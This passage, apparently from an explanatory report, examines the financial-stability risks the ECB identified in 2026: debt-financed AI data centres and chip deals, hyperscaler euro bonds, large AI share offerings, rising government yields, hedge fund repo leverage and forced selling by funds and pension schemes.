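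The $4 trillion consists of commitments the ECB found in the companies' own filings, not secret borrowing, and the companies will get computing power and buildings in return. If demand for AI keeps growing, these commitments are the ordinary future costs of a larger business, but they become a burden if earnings disappoint. In that case, the ECB expects the debt behind the building programme to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings to worsen.

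The study compares the rapid move into debt with the dot-com boom and with the American subprime mortgage boom before 2008. Lichtenberg illustrates the second comparison with Citigroup, which in December 2007 took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had kept off its books. Those vehicles resemble Beignet, but they had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, and they failed when lenders would not renew. Beignet's bonds run until 2049, and its lenders can sell them at a loss but cannot demand repayment at short notice. Trouble at Hyperion would therefore probably develop much more slowly than the 2007 crisis did.

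### Circular financing: Anthropic's chips

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic arranged to use more than $60 billion of AI chips in a deal called Project North Star. 李 describes it as the largest debt financing of AI infrastructure so far. Broadcom, which designs the chips with Google, was the supplier and also guaranteed most of the borrowing. The deal works like this:

1. The parties set up a shell company, which has no business apart from this deal.
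2. The shell company borrows about $42 billion from a group of banks, with a guarantee from Broadcom, and about $18 billion of riskier debt without one. Blackstone, an investment firm, provides half of the riskier part.
3. The shell company spends the money on the chips.
4. Anthropic rents the chips' computing power, and the shell company uses the rent to repay its lenders.
5. If Anthropic cannot pay, Broadcom has to cover the guaranteed loans.

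Broadcom could make the sale on these terms only by providing a guarantee, so the revenue partly reflects how much risk Broadcom will accept. The best evidence of demand is what Anthropic's customers pay for its AI models, but that money arrives later, in much smaller amounts, and is not visible in Broadcom's sales. If several suppliers support their customers in this way, their combined order books will overstate how much AI people are willing to pay for. The ECB's study makes the same point about chip makers and cloud providers, saying that each company's reported demand depends partly on its own financing decisions.

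Profits can be circular too, with a supplier's profit rising because investors have become more optimistic about its customer. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and when those stakes gain value, the gain appears in their accounts as "other income", according to a footnote Lichtenberg found in the study. Nvidia has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power.

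A loss would spread through the same links. If Anthropic's sales collapsed and it stopped paying rent, the shell company would have to sell the chips or rent them to someone else. If it raised $30 billion, the banks would take all of it, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $12 billion, and the unguaranteed lenders would lose their $18 billion. (These figures ignore any rent Anthropic had already paid.) Broadcom would also lose a large customer at the same time, and Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia would write down their stakes. Losses this large would require a slump across the industry, because if only Anthropic were in difficulty, its rivals would want the chips and would pay far more for them.

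Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases, as car makers do. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to new telecoms companies in the late 1990s and lost billions when they failed. Its lending was riskier than a car maker's because it had a small number of borrowers who all depended on the same boom, whereas a car maker has millions who are unlikely to fail together. AI suppliers are closer to Lucent's position, though their main customers are much stronger than Lucent's were.

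The lenders' behaviour is somewhat reassuring, because the danger before 2008 was that lenders asked for too little. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had to offer the guarantee and a higher interest rate at the last stage before the deal could close. 李 takes this as a sign of how nervous lenders have become, and infers that smaller companies must be finding it even harder to borrow. Demanding guarantees limits lenders' losses, although it moves some of the risk to the guarantor.

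### Borrowing in euros

On 2 November, the day Vujčić spoke in Dublin, Alphabet announced that it was borrowing €6 billion, according to Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). A company that has already sold many dollar bonds can often get a better price by finding buyers elsewhere.

*Big tech’s growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) covers this trend in Box 4 of the Review. Hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August. By November, their bonds made up nearly 8% of euro bonds with more than ten years to run and an investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. According to Xinhua, the ECB is concerned that these bond sales directly expose euro area investors to a fall in AI valuations. In August, ECB economists pointed out that the bonds also compete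 with government debt for investors' money, according to Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe*.

Investors could lose money on these bonds even if the companies repaid them in full. Take a 20-year bond that pays 4% a year and sells for €100. If investors later demand a 5% return from that company, the bond's price falls to about €87.50. If all €40 billion were in bonds like this one, the total loss would be about €5 billion. The euro area's financial system could easily absorb that, so the growth in the amount matters more than its current size.

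A bond's spread is the extra yield it offers over a safe benchmark. Colliander reports that the ECB found spreads on the hyperscalers' bonds have already widened compared with those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long maturities. The ECB suggests that investors may find the ratings too generous.

A simpler explanation is that the companies have sold so many bonds that they have to offer more to find buyers. Schmedders blames heavy issuance for a recent fall in AI bond prices. Funds run by Pimco, a large bond investor, had bought about $18 billion of debt for a Meta data centre in 2025 and $10 billion for an Oracle one in April 2026. By late October they had sold around half of each, at a profit, before prices fell. A glut of bonds is less worrying than doubts about repayment, but either makes the next data centre more expensive to finance.

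### Large share offerings and index funds

Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because it never has to repay its shareholders. ECB staff estimate that initial public offerings in the United States will raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with about $44 billion in 2025. As a share of the American economy, the total is on course to pass the dot-com peak. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns AI businesses, led the way in June. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to press reports, the company might raise $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

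Buyers have little information with which to price such companies. Anthropic's offering documents imply a potential market of up to $40 trillion a year if it could meet all demand, 李 writes, or about a third of world output. The ECB's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (2026), a special feature in the Review, examines how offerings of this size affect financial stability, including through the small savers who come to own the shares.

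Many of those savers will buy through index funds, without ever deciding to. An index fund holds the companies in an index in proportion to their market value, usually counting only the shares that the public can trade. Suppose index funds own a fifth of every company in an index, and a newcomer joins with 1 billion tradable shares. To match the index, the funds need 200 million of those shares, which cost $20 billion at $100 each and $40 billion at $200. Someone who thought $200 was too much would buy fewer shares or none, but the funds need 200 million at either price. They raise the money by selling a little of everything else they own.

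This matters more when a newly listed company is very large and joins an index quickly. Some index providers add such companies within weeks of their first day of trading, when the price has almost no history. Founders and early investors typically sell only a small part of the company at first and must wait some months to sell more. When they do, the number of tradable shares rises and so does the company's weight in the index. The funds tracking the index then have to buy a fifth of the additional shares whether or not the price is sensible, which gives insiders a large group of buyers.

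But index funds cannot hold a price up on their own. Other investors know roughly when the funds will buy, so they can buy earlier and sell to them. Partly for this reason, the price jump that companies used to get on joining the S&P 500 had largely disappeared by the 2010s. The same may not happen with newcomers worth more than $1 trillion, because few investors have enough money to buy the shares needed to meet the funds' demand.

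The ECB's worries about debt and about share offerings are also in some tension, because money raised from shareholders can absorb losses before any lender suffers. If Anthropic raises $100 billion by selling shares, savers might pay too much for them, but banks and bond investors would be safer than if it had borrowed the same amount.

### Which borrowers are strong?

The usual reply to these concerns is that the largest borrowers are among the world's most profitable companies and have little debt for their size. The figures mostly support this. The five companies owed $350 billion in July, about six months of their operating cash flow. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded in January that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but added that the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

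The reply has weakened since then. Most hyperscalers' cash flow after investment turned negative in 2026, and the six-month comparison leaves out leases they have signed but not yet recorded. It also describes Oracle poorly, because Oracle has much more debt relative to its profits than the other four.

It does not cover the companies that depend on the giants. CoreWeave earned about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. Schmedders notes that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. To finish repaying that loan, CoreWeave will have to find new customers or persuade existing ones to stay. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. That promise is valuable if only CoreWeave loses customers, but in a general slump Nvidia would have to honour it while its own chip sales were falling.

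AI developers are another exception, as Anthropic's need for a guarantor shows, and so are the separate companies that own data centres. Meta has a second venture like Hyperion, in El Paso, Texas, for which the company Sopaipilla sold about $12.5 billion of bonds. S&P has lowered its outlook on Meta's rating to negative and, Schmedders notes, lowered the outlooks of both data centre companies too. An investor who had bought both companies' bonds to spread the risk was in effect relying on Meta's credit for both.

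The five companies could also cause losses without defaulting. If lenders refused them new money, they would have to cut investment from $801 billion to at most $707 billion, or by about 12%, unless they drew on savings. They could still pay everything they owed, but chip makers would lose orders they had counted on, CoreWeave would struggle to replace expiring contracts, and the profit forecasts behind AI share prices would have to come down.

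## Why are government bond markets under strain?

AI companies are borrowing heavily while governments also need more money than usual and have to pay higher interest rates to borrow it. The ECB projects that long-term government yields, already at their highest in about two decades, will rise further in the coming years, according to Xinhua.

### How far yields have risen

At the end of 2025, the American government paid about 4.2% a year to borrow for ten years, Germany about 2.9%, and France and Italy about 3.5% each. The war between the United States and Iran then pushed up energy prices early in 2026, and European yields rose sharply. The American ten-year yield passed 5% on 14 September. The gap between French and German ten-year yields jumped in October and had narrowed somewhat by mid-November, according to *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility* in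 Hedgeweek, which covers the hedge fund industry.

France pays as much as Italy to borrow, even though Italy's debt is much larger relative to its economy. France has been running the larger deficit, and its divided parliament has struggled to pass budgets. Investors seem to care at least as much about where a country's debt is heading as about how big it is.

The rise in Europe looks less dramatic over a longer period. In a speech published on 2 December, Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, put the ten-year euro swap rate about 0.65 percentage points above its 2024 average, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Lane links rise in long-term euro yields to global forces*. The swap rate is the fixed rate that traders exchange for ten years of overnight interest, and it serves as a benchmark for the whole euro area. Part of the rise came before the war. German yields jumped in March 2025, when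 the parties forming the next government agreed to borrow heavily for defence and infrastructure.

Yields like these were common in the mid-2000s, when few people thought government bonds were in trouble. Governments now owe far more, and different investors hold their bonds.

### What pushed yields up

The yield on a ten-year government bond has two main parts. One is the average short-term interest rate investors expect over the ten years, which depends mostly on central banks. The other is the term premium, the extra return investors demand for fixing their rate for so long. If they expect short-term rates to average 2.5% and want a premium of 0.5 percentage points, the yield is 3%.

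The energy shock affects the first part. Higher energy prices raise inflation, and according to the ECB's Review, the major central banks responded in 2026 by raising their policy rates, and investors expected more increases. These increases have a small effect on long-term yields. If the ECB raised its rate by one percentage point and reversed the increase after two years, the rate's average over ten years would rise by only 0.2 points.

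Lane's account fits this arithmetic. He attributed the rise in medium-term yields mainly to the energy shock and the ECB's expected response, and the rise at longer horizons mainly to a higher term premium. Investors expect larger and more frequent supply shocks, and they also have to absorb more long-term bonds. Governments are selling more of them, while the ECB, which bought them on a large scale until 2022, no longer replaces those that mature. Lane saw no sign that investors had lost confidence in stable long-run inflation, which would have been a much worse reason for yields to rise.

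Vujčić put more weight on public finances. He said in his Frankfurt speech on 16 November that "growing concerns about debt sustainability" had helped drive up yields, Morningstar reports. Both explanations can be true. Doubts about France can hardly explain the rise in the swap rate, which does not depend on any government's promise to repay, but they do affect the gap between French and German yields. Lane agreed that the global rise had exposed weaknesses in individual countries and widened such gaps.

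Higher yields damage public finances slowly. A government might owe 100% of its country's yearly output, renew an eighth of that debt each year and run a deficit of 5% of output. If yields rise by one percentage point, it pays the higher rate on borrowing worth 17.5% of output in the first year, which costs it an extra 0.175% of output. After eight years, the extra cost is more than 1% of output a year. That is a large sum for a government that already has trouble agreeing on cuts, but the slow increase gives it time to act.

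Investors who expect a government to put off the cuts can demand a higher yield now, without waiting eight years, which makes the cuts needed larger. This feedback loop is the main reason a country with manageable debts can still get into trouble. In the Review's foreword, Vujčić called fiscal consolidation, meaning smaller deficits, "overdue".

### Duration

Duration measures how much a bond's price falls when yields rise. It is roughly the average number of years an investor waits for the bond's payments, counting large payments more than small ones, and it gives a simple rule:

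percentage change in price ≈ –duration × change in yield in percentage points

A ten-year bond that pays 4% a year and trades at face value has a duration of about 8, which means it loses about 8% of its value if yields rise by one percentage point (7.7% to be exact, because duration slightly overstates large losses). The rise of 0.65 points in the euro swap rate since 2024 implies a loss of about 5% on such a bond. That is unpleasant but not alarming, because the loss was spread over nearly two years and the bond paid interest throughout.

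Some investors even gain when yields rise. A pension fund that must pay out €100 million in twenty years needs about €55 million today if it can earn 3% a year, but only about €46 million if it can earn 4%. If its bonds have a duration of 8, they lose about €4 million in value, but the fund needs about €9 million less to cover the payout. The Review describes insurers and pension funds as weathering the rise in yields.

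The danger is greater for anyone who may have to sell early. The American lender Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after it sold safe bonds at a $1.8 billion loss to meet withdrawals and frightened its remaining depositors. A 5% loss on safe bonds is also serious for an investor who bought them almost entirely with borrowed money.

### Hedge funds and repo

Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors, usually pay for government bonds through repo. The fund gives its bonds to a bank as security for a loan and agrees to buy them back for slightly more money, often the next day or week. It then has to repay the loan or renew it. The bank normally lends a little less than the bonds are worth, and this difference, called the haircut, protects the bank if the bonds fall in price.

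Suppose a fund buys €100 million of bonds with €98 million of borrowed money and €2 million of its own. If the price falls by 1%, the bonds are worth €99 million and the fund has lost half its own money. If the bonds have a duration of 8, yields need to rise by only an eighth of a percentage point to cause this loss, which can happen in a day.

The bank now applies the same 2% haircut to bonds worth €99 million, so it will lend only about €97 million. The fund must find almost €1 million in cash at once. If it has no spare cash, it has to sell bonds. With €1 million of its own money and a 2% haircut, it can hold only €50 million of bonds, so it must sell €49 million, nearly half of its position. One fund's sales have little effect on the price, but if many funds hold similar bonds, their sales push the price down and force further sales.

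Haircuts are often smaller than 2%. Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the BIS, said in November 2025 that about 70% of dollar repo loans made directly to hedge funds, and half of those in euros, had no haircut, according to Hedgeweek's *BIS chief calls for tighter controls on hedge fund leverage*. Some of these loans are safer than they sound, because the bank may hold other collateral from the same fund. But without a haircut, the loan's terms don't limit how much the fund can borrow.

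The example exaggerates the danger for funds that hedge their bonds. In a basis trade, a fund buys a bond and sells a futures contract, which commits it to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. The bond might cost €99.80 and the contract might pay €100. If bond prices fall, the fund loses on the bond but gains a similar amount on the contract, so it keeps its small profit. Funds borrow heavily to make such a small profit worthwhile. The ECB's May 2026 Review put their positions at roughly 25 times their own money, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market*.

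A basis trade loses money when the bond's price falls relative to the futures contract's. If the bond falls by €1 and the contract by only 50 cents, a fund with €4 of its own money behind each bond loses an eighth of that money. To get out, it has to sell the bond and buy back the contract, which widens the price gap for every other fund in the same trade.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that bets on the level of yields and on the gap between yields at different maturities were among the most common strategies in Europe, Hedgeweek reports. Basis trades are not the most common strategy there. The bets on yields offer less protection than basis trades, or none, when yields move the wrong way.

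One such bet lost money in March 2026, when the war led investors to expect rate increases. Many hedge funds had wagered that thirty-year euro interest rates would rise relative to ten-year ones, partly because Dutch pension reforms were reducing demand for very long-dated assets. Tunstead (2026) reported in *Hedge funds retreat to sidelines in euro steepeners* that many funds left as their losses reached preset limits. The crowded position shrank quickly, but no wider crisis followed.

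The ECB worries about these funds now because they have replaced steadier buyers. Pension funds have cut back in parts of the market, and the ECB's own holdings are shrinking. Banks retreated after 2008, when tighter rules made holding and trading bonds more expensive, and the BIS found that investment funds and hedge funds grew fastest in their place. The Review therefore includes *The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets* (Schmidt, 2026), a study of hedge funds' repo borrowing.

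Vujčić said that five large firms accounted for a substantial share of hedge fund trading in European government bonds, according to Hedgeweek. This concentration makes the funds easier to supervise, but a decision at one of them can move the whole market. The ECB warned that a rapid exit could raise yields sharply even if the economy had not changed.

The same funds also make government borrowing cheaper. Hedgeweek's *Governments lean on hedge funds to absorb rising bond issuance* describes how they have been buying large amounts of new debt as traditional buyers step back, and the ECB acknowledges that they help others to trade. If they left, governments would have to offer higher yields to attract other buyers. Making repo slightly more expensive would probably not drive them away. Knab's *Elastic cash inelastic repo* reports research on German government bonds which found that a 10% rise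 in repo costs cut hedge funds' borrowing by only 1%.

Hedge funds were among the sellers in October's sell-off of French bonds, and Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny* describes the attention this brought them. If the spiral in the example had begun, banks would have demanded larger haircuts or refused to renew loans. Instead, the French repo market remained largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. Vujčić made a similar point about earlier episodes, in which hedge funds made price moves worse but markets then settled. The spiral is possible, but a bad month for one country's bonds is not enough to start it.

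### Unusually cheap borrowing for companies

In November 2025 the ECB described spreads on company bonds as tight by historical standards, meaning investors accepted very little extra yield for the risk of default. A year later, Box 2 of the Review examined how prices in euro area markets would change if those spreads widened.

A narrow spread gives investors little protection. Suppose a company's bond has a duration of 5 and yields 0.8 percentage points more than a government bond. If the spread widens to 1.8 points, the company's bond loses about 5% of its value, which is more than six years' worth of the extra yield. In an ordinary recession, government yields fall at the same time and offset part of the loss. If government yields rise by a point instead, the bond loses about 10% in total.

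Narrow corporate bond spreads may partly reflect doubts about governments. In 2025 the bonds of several large French companies, including L'Oréal and Airbus, yielded less than French government bonds of similar maturity. These companies earn most of their money abroad, so investors had some reason to trust them more than the French state. But a company's spread over French government bonds shrinks when the government's credit worsens, even if the company is no safer. The ECB's study of AI debt found that hyperscalers' spreads have already begun to widen, so AI borrowers may be the first to lose their narrow spreads.

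### Competition for savings

Higher government yields lower the present value of distant profits, as the dividend formula showed, and AI shares depend on such profits more than most shares do. AI borrowing can also raise government yields, because AI companies and governments borrow from the same savers. Vujčić said in Frankfurt that AI's financing needs "raise questions" about whether AI debt could push up borrowing costs or crowd out other investment. His caution is appropriate, because the amounts suggest a modest effect so far.

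The US federal deficit is close to $2 trillion a year, roughly ten times what the hyperscalers had raised in the US bond market by mid-November. The hyperscalers' euro bonds are tiny compared with euro area government debt of well over €13 trillion, though they matter more among very long bonds.

Technology companies' bond sales understate how much they compete with governments for investors' money. When Microsoft pays for a data centre out of its own cash, it has less to return to shareholders, who might have bought government bonds with it. Total investment is therefore the better measure. At the five largest spenders, it was on course to rise by about $385 billion in 2026. That increase is about a fifth of the American deficit, enough to have some effect on yields but not to be the main cause of the strain.

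If AI succeeds, it could raise yields and still improve government finances. Faster growth tends to raise interest rates, because companies want to invest more and people who expect to be richer save less. It also raises tax revenue. Suppose a government owes 100% of output and pays 3% interest on average, while its economy grows by 3% a year in cash terms. If it balances its budget before interest, its debt stays level relative to output. The same is true if interest and growth both rise to 4%. Debt becomes harder to manage if yields rise now but growth comes later, or if the growth comes mainly in the United States while European governments still pay the higher rates.

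### What bonds would do if AI shares fell

When shares fall, investors often move money into government bonds, whose prices rise and cushion the loss. But funds that needed cash quickly, for instance because their own investors were withdrawing money, have sometimes sold government bonds because these were the easiest assets to sell.

| Episode | American shares | Ten-year American government yield |
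|---|---|---|
| Dot-com crash, 2000–2002 | Fell by about half | Fell from about 6% to below 4% |
| Banking crisis, September–December 2008 | Fell by about 30% | Fell from about 3.8% to 2.2% |
| Pandemic, February–March 2020 | Fell by about a third | Fell to about 0.5%, then rose to 1.2% in nine days |
| Inflation, 2022 | Fell by about a fifth | Rose from about 1.5% to 3.9% |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Fell by about 12% in four trading days | Fell to about 4%, then rose to 4.5% within a week |

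Governments are in a weaker position now than they were before the dot-com crash, the closest precedent for a fall in AI shares. Bonds rose in value during that crash because investment collapsed, inflation was low and the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.25% by the end of 2002. The American government had also begun with a budget surplus. Lower tax revenue helped turn that into a deficit by 2002, but investors were still willing to lend to it. The BIS warned in its 2026 annual report that high debt and interest costs now leave governments less able to respond to a recession, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Inflation and debt are risks to growth and stability* (2026).

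In March 2020 investors first bought government bonds, then sold them for cash. Hedge funds were abandoning basis trades, and the selling stopped only when the Federal Reserve bought enormous quantities of bonds. British pension funds, which had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds, were forced to sell in September 2022 after a poorly received budget. Thirty-year yields rose by more than a percentage point in under a week before the Bank of England stepped in. The forced selling lasted days or weeks in both cases, but it might have gone on much longer without central bank intervention.

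Inflation caused shares and bonds to fall together for most of 2022, without a market panic. Central banks were raising rates then, as they are in late 2026. Chip shares and American government bonds also fell together on 14 September 2026. An investor who counts on bonds to offset losses on AI shares may therefore be disappointed if oil prices are rising at the time.

Still, judging by past episodes, safe bonds would probably gain from a lasting fall in AI shares, perhaps after some days of forced selling. Such a fall would probably reduce investment in data centres and demand for chips, power and loans, which would lower inflation and give central banks a reason to cut rates. An energy shock could delay those cuts.

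Investors would not see every euro area government's bonds as safe. After the tariff announcement of April 2025, some investors moved from American bonds to European ones, and the ECB found that euro area governments had benefited from this flight to safety, as Finadium's *ECB* reports. German bonds gained most clearly. In March 2020, however, Italy's ten-year yield rose from about 1% to well over 2% in a few weeks, while Germany's stayed below zero. Italy's yield fell only after the ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases. A fall in AI shares in 2026 or 2027 could well lower Germany's borrowing costs and raise those of France or Italy.

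## How could losses at funds and other non-banks spread?

A fall in AI shares would reach Europe mainly through investment funds, insurers and pension funds, because banks own few of these shares. Most of these investors could bear the loss. But losses could spread to other markets if many of them needed cash at the same time and sold whatever they could, including assets unrelated to AI.

### Who owns AI shares and debt

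Euro area non-banks held securities worth about €17 trillion at the end of 2025, up from €11 trillion in early 2018, according to the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York. Investment funds held around 60% of the total.

| Type | Approximate size | What could force it to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | €10 trillion of securities | Investors withdraw money |
| Insurers | €9 trillion of total assets | Customers cancel policies, or derivatives lose money |
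| Pension funds | €3.7 trillion of total assets | Derivatives lose money |
| Hedge funds | Much smaller, and many of the important ones operate from outside the euro area | Lenders demand more collateral |

The total assets of insurers and pension funds are calculated from their private credit holdings, which Insurance Journal (2026) gives both in euros and as a share of total assets. These totals overlap with the total for investment funds, because insurers and pension funds hold part of their money through those funds.

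Colliander, citing the November Review, reports that American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of euro area non-banks' shareholdings. The range probably reflects differences between types of non-bank. If shares are about 40% of the €17 trillion, which is a guess, the American technology and AI holdings are worth €1.1 trillion to €1.8 trillion.

The ECB's figures on "AI-related" companies cover different groups, so adding them together would be meaningless. The 16% to 26% is for American technology and AI companies together, so it includes firms that sell little AI and excludes European ones that depend on it, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The ECB's study of AI debt covers eight named companies, including Anthropic, which had not yet listed its shares.

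The August blog post by ECB economists separately estimates that households hold €440 billion of American technology shares, most of it through funds. The estimate uses market values from the third quarter of 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, so it is over a year old. Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely* reports that much of the money is in the Magnificent Seven. Household ownership of funds is rising rapidly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026), both directly and through pension schemes and unit-linked insurance, a savings policy whose value rises and falls with the funds behind it. Customers with these policies bear any losses on the shares, even though the shares are on the insurer's balance sheet.

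Funds have also begun to buy AI companies' bonds. Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that euro area investors had absorbed the hyperscalers' new bonds smoothly, with only small and temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and spread to a wider range of companies, which would presumably include weaker ones.

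Private credit is harder to trace to AI because lenders rarely disclose details of their loans. Euro area insurers hold about €211 billion in private credit, or 2.3% of their assets, and pension funds hold €52 billion, or 1.4%, but only part of this is linked to AI.

### From falling prices to forced sales

Most funds let investors withdraw money on any working day, but many cannot sell their assets that fast without accepting a lower price. This liquidity mismatch causes no trouble as long as new money roughly balances withdrawals.

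A fund might hold €5 million in cash and €95 million in shares. If shares fall by 20%, its shares are worth €76 million and the whole fund €81 million. Worried investors then withdraw a tenth of that, or €8.1 million. The fund pays out its €5 million in cash and sells €3.1 million of shares to cover the rest.

The fund now has no cash for the next withdrawal. To bring cash back to 5% of its assets, the manager has to sell about €6.7 million of shares in total, nearly 9% of the fund's holding. A prudent manager who rebuilds the cash therefore sells more than twice as much as one who doesn't, and share prices fall further when many managers do this.

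Even so, these sales would probably not overwhelm the market for the biggest AI shares. If 10,000 such funds, with a total of €1 trillion before the fall, all did the same, they would sell €67 billion of shares. Investors often trade more than $100 billion of Magnificent Seven shares in a day. They would buy the extra shares, but at a lower price.

Corporate bonds are a bigger problem because many do not trade at all on a typical day. The ECB warned in May 2026 that sudden withdrawals could be particularly hard for corporate bond funds, which keep little cash or other liquid assets.

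These funds can also give investors a reason to leave early. Suppose 100 investors each hold one €100 unit in a bond fund, but selling its bonds quickly would raise 5% less than their official value. If 20 investors leave at €100 each, the fund has to sell bonds officially worth €2,105 to pay them €2,000. The remaining 80 units are then worth about €98.70 each. If 50 investors leave, the remaining units are worth about €94.70 each. Investors who expect many others to leave therefore do better by leaving too. Many European funds can charge departing investors for the cost of selling, which weakens this incentive if managers use the power in time.

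Insurers and pension funds face fewer withdrawals because workers normally cannot take out their pensions when share prices fall, and cancelling an insurance policy often costs money. These investors can wait for prices to recover, or buy what others are selling. But many of them use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a price or an interest rate, and losses on a derivative can lead to a margin call, a demand for cash that can be due within a day.

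A pension fund might own $100 million of American shares and agree to sell $100 million for euros in three months, which protects it if the dollar falls. If the dollar rises by 5%, the fund owes about $5 million on the contract. The dollar's rise also makes its shares worth more in euros, but that gain is unrealised, and the fund must meet the margin call in cash. If the shares have meanwhile fallen by 20%, it must raise that cash after a large loss. The dollar rose during the panics of 2008 and March 2020, but fell in April 2025, when American tariffs set off the turmoil.

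A fund that needs cash will often sell its safest bonds, or shares in European companies that have held their value. Selling pushes down their prices, so the other owners of those assets lose money too, including people who avoided investing in AI.

An ECB scenario from May 2026 assumes a severe shock in private credit that spreads to risky company loans, bonds and shares. In this scenario, pension funds lose 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers about 4%, according to The Portugal Post (2026). For pension funds that is around €200 billion, four times their holdings of private credit, so most of the loss must come from falling prices of other assets. The scenario is deliberately severe and is not a forecast.

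In the November Review's chapter on non-banks, the ECB concludes that the sector remains vulnerable to "correlated valuation losses", meaning that shares, company bonds and government bonds could all fall together. A fund that spread its money across all three would then have nothing to sell at a good price. The Review also warns that rising leverage and withdrawals could expose investment funds' shortage of liquid assets, but says that insurers and pension funds have so far coped with higher yields and volatile markets.

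Borrowing speeds up the sequence, as with the hedge funds that finance government bonds through repo. The same thing happened with AI shares in July 2026, when the American hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse. Its assets under management shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion after leveraged AI bets went wrong, Colliander reports. A fund that borrows $2 for every $1 of its own would lose the same share of its own money if its holdings fell by 26%. The fund's near-collapse did not start a general crisis.

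### March 2020 and the British pension funds

Much of the evidence for the claim that non-banks make shocks worse comes from two episodes. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the world economy, investors withdrew roughly 3% of the money in European funds within a month, and about 30% of the money in one group of American money market funds in two weeks. Companies use money market funds much like bank accounts. These funds had been lending to banks and companies by buying debt due within weeks or months, and when they stopped, even sound firms found it very difficult to borrow short-term.

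The fund industry replies that nearly all funds paid their investors on time. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, examined several hundred corporate bond and property funds after the episode and found that only a few had suspended withdrawals. The industry also argues that a fund, unlike a bank, doesn't promise to repay a fixed amount, since its investors agree to take whatever the assets are worth. And if households owned the shares directly, they would still sell them when frightened.

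But a fund can pay everyone on time and still push prices down, because it raises the money by selling. Central banks also began buying bonds on a huge scale in mid-March, which gave funds a market to sell into. Nobody knows how many funds would have suspended withdrawals without that help. The industry has a good case that funds are safe for their own investors, but its claim that they do no harm to others is weaker.

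Borrowing played a larger role than withdrawals in the British episode of September 2022. Pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold long-term government bonds so that the schemes' assets move in line with the pensions they must pay. The funds borrowed so that the schemes could cover more of their pension promises with less cash.

Suppose an LDI fund has £100 of its own and £200 of borrowed money, all invested in bonds with a duration of 20. If yields rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about 20% and are worth £240. The fund still owes £200, so it has only £40 of its own, and its holdings have gone from three times its own money to six times. To get back to three times, it must sell £120 of bonds, half its holdings, or persuade the pension schemes that invest in it to put in £40.

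Higher yields had reduced the present value of future pensions, so many pension schemes were in better financial health than before. But they couldn't raise cash quickly enough, especially where one fund served dozens of small schemes whose trustees had to approve the payment. The funds sold bonds, which pushed yields up again and forced other LDI funds to sell.

The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September and bought £19.3 billion of bonds over the next two and a half weeks. Its staff later estimated that forced selling by LDI funds caused at least half of the fall in bond prices. The selling stopped once the funds had cash, even though the government's budget plans were still largely in place, which is very clear evidence that the funds had amplified the fall.

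Neither crisis began with expensive shares. A closer test came in 2022, when each of the Magnificent Seven lost between about a quarter and two-thirds of its value. Funds paid their investors and no financial crisis followed. But the losses were spread over a year, which gave investors time to adjust. The companies also had much less debt than in 2026 and made up a smaller part of European savers' portfolios.

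The financial system can probably absorb a large fall in AI shares if the fall is slow and the owners have not borrowed. This is much less certain if the fall is quick and bonds drop at the same time. In spring 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, the ECB found that non-banks had stayed resilient, but said renewed volatility could lead to margin calls and more withdrawals from riskier funds.

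### Why Dublin was a fitting place for the warning

Irish investment funds held about €5 trillion in 2025, roughly eight times Ireland's yearly output. That output figure overstates the size of the Irish economy because it includes the profits of foreign multinationals. Ireland is also one of the main European bases for money market funds, and many of the LDI funds that had to sell British bonds in 2022 were Irish.

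Ireland has an unusually direct connection to AI shares. Irish funds hold around 70% of the money in European exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell on a stock exchange like ordinary shares. One reason is that Irish funds generally pay 15% tax on American dividends under Ireland's treaty with the United States, while funds in many other places pay 30%. A German or Italian saver with a world index fund may well own part of an Irish fund in which Nvidia is one of the largest holdings.

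Unlike the fund in the example above, an ETF may not need to sell anything when investors leave, because they usually sell to other investors on the exchange. If sellers greatly outnumber buyers, specialised trading firms buy the ETF's shares, exchange them with the fund for the underlying company shares, and sell those. The fund avoids a cash shortage, but the pressure on share prices is much the same as if it had sold the company shares itself.

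Irish taxpayers and savers would bear only a small part of the losses at Irish funds, because the money comes largely from abroad. The managers may work in London or New York, and the assets are in many countries. Kurzy.cz's *Why we need an EU perspective* argues that national supervision leaves blind spots when funds operate across borders like this. The Central Bank of Ireland oversees the Irish funds, but a withdrawal in Munich could cause a sale in New York, and no single authority would see all of it.

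### How trouble could reach banks

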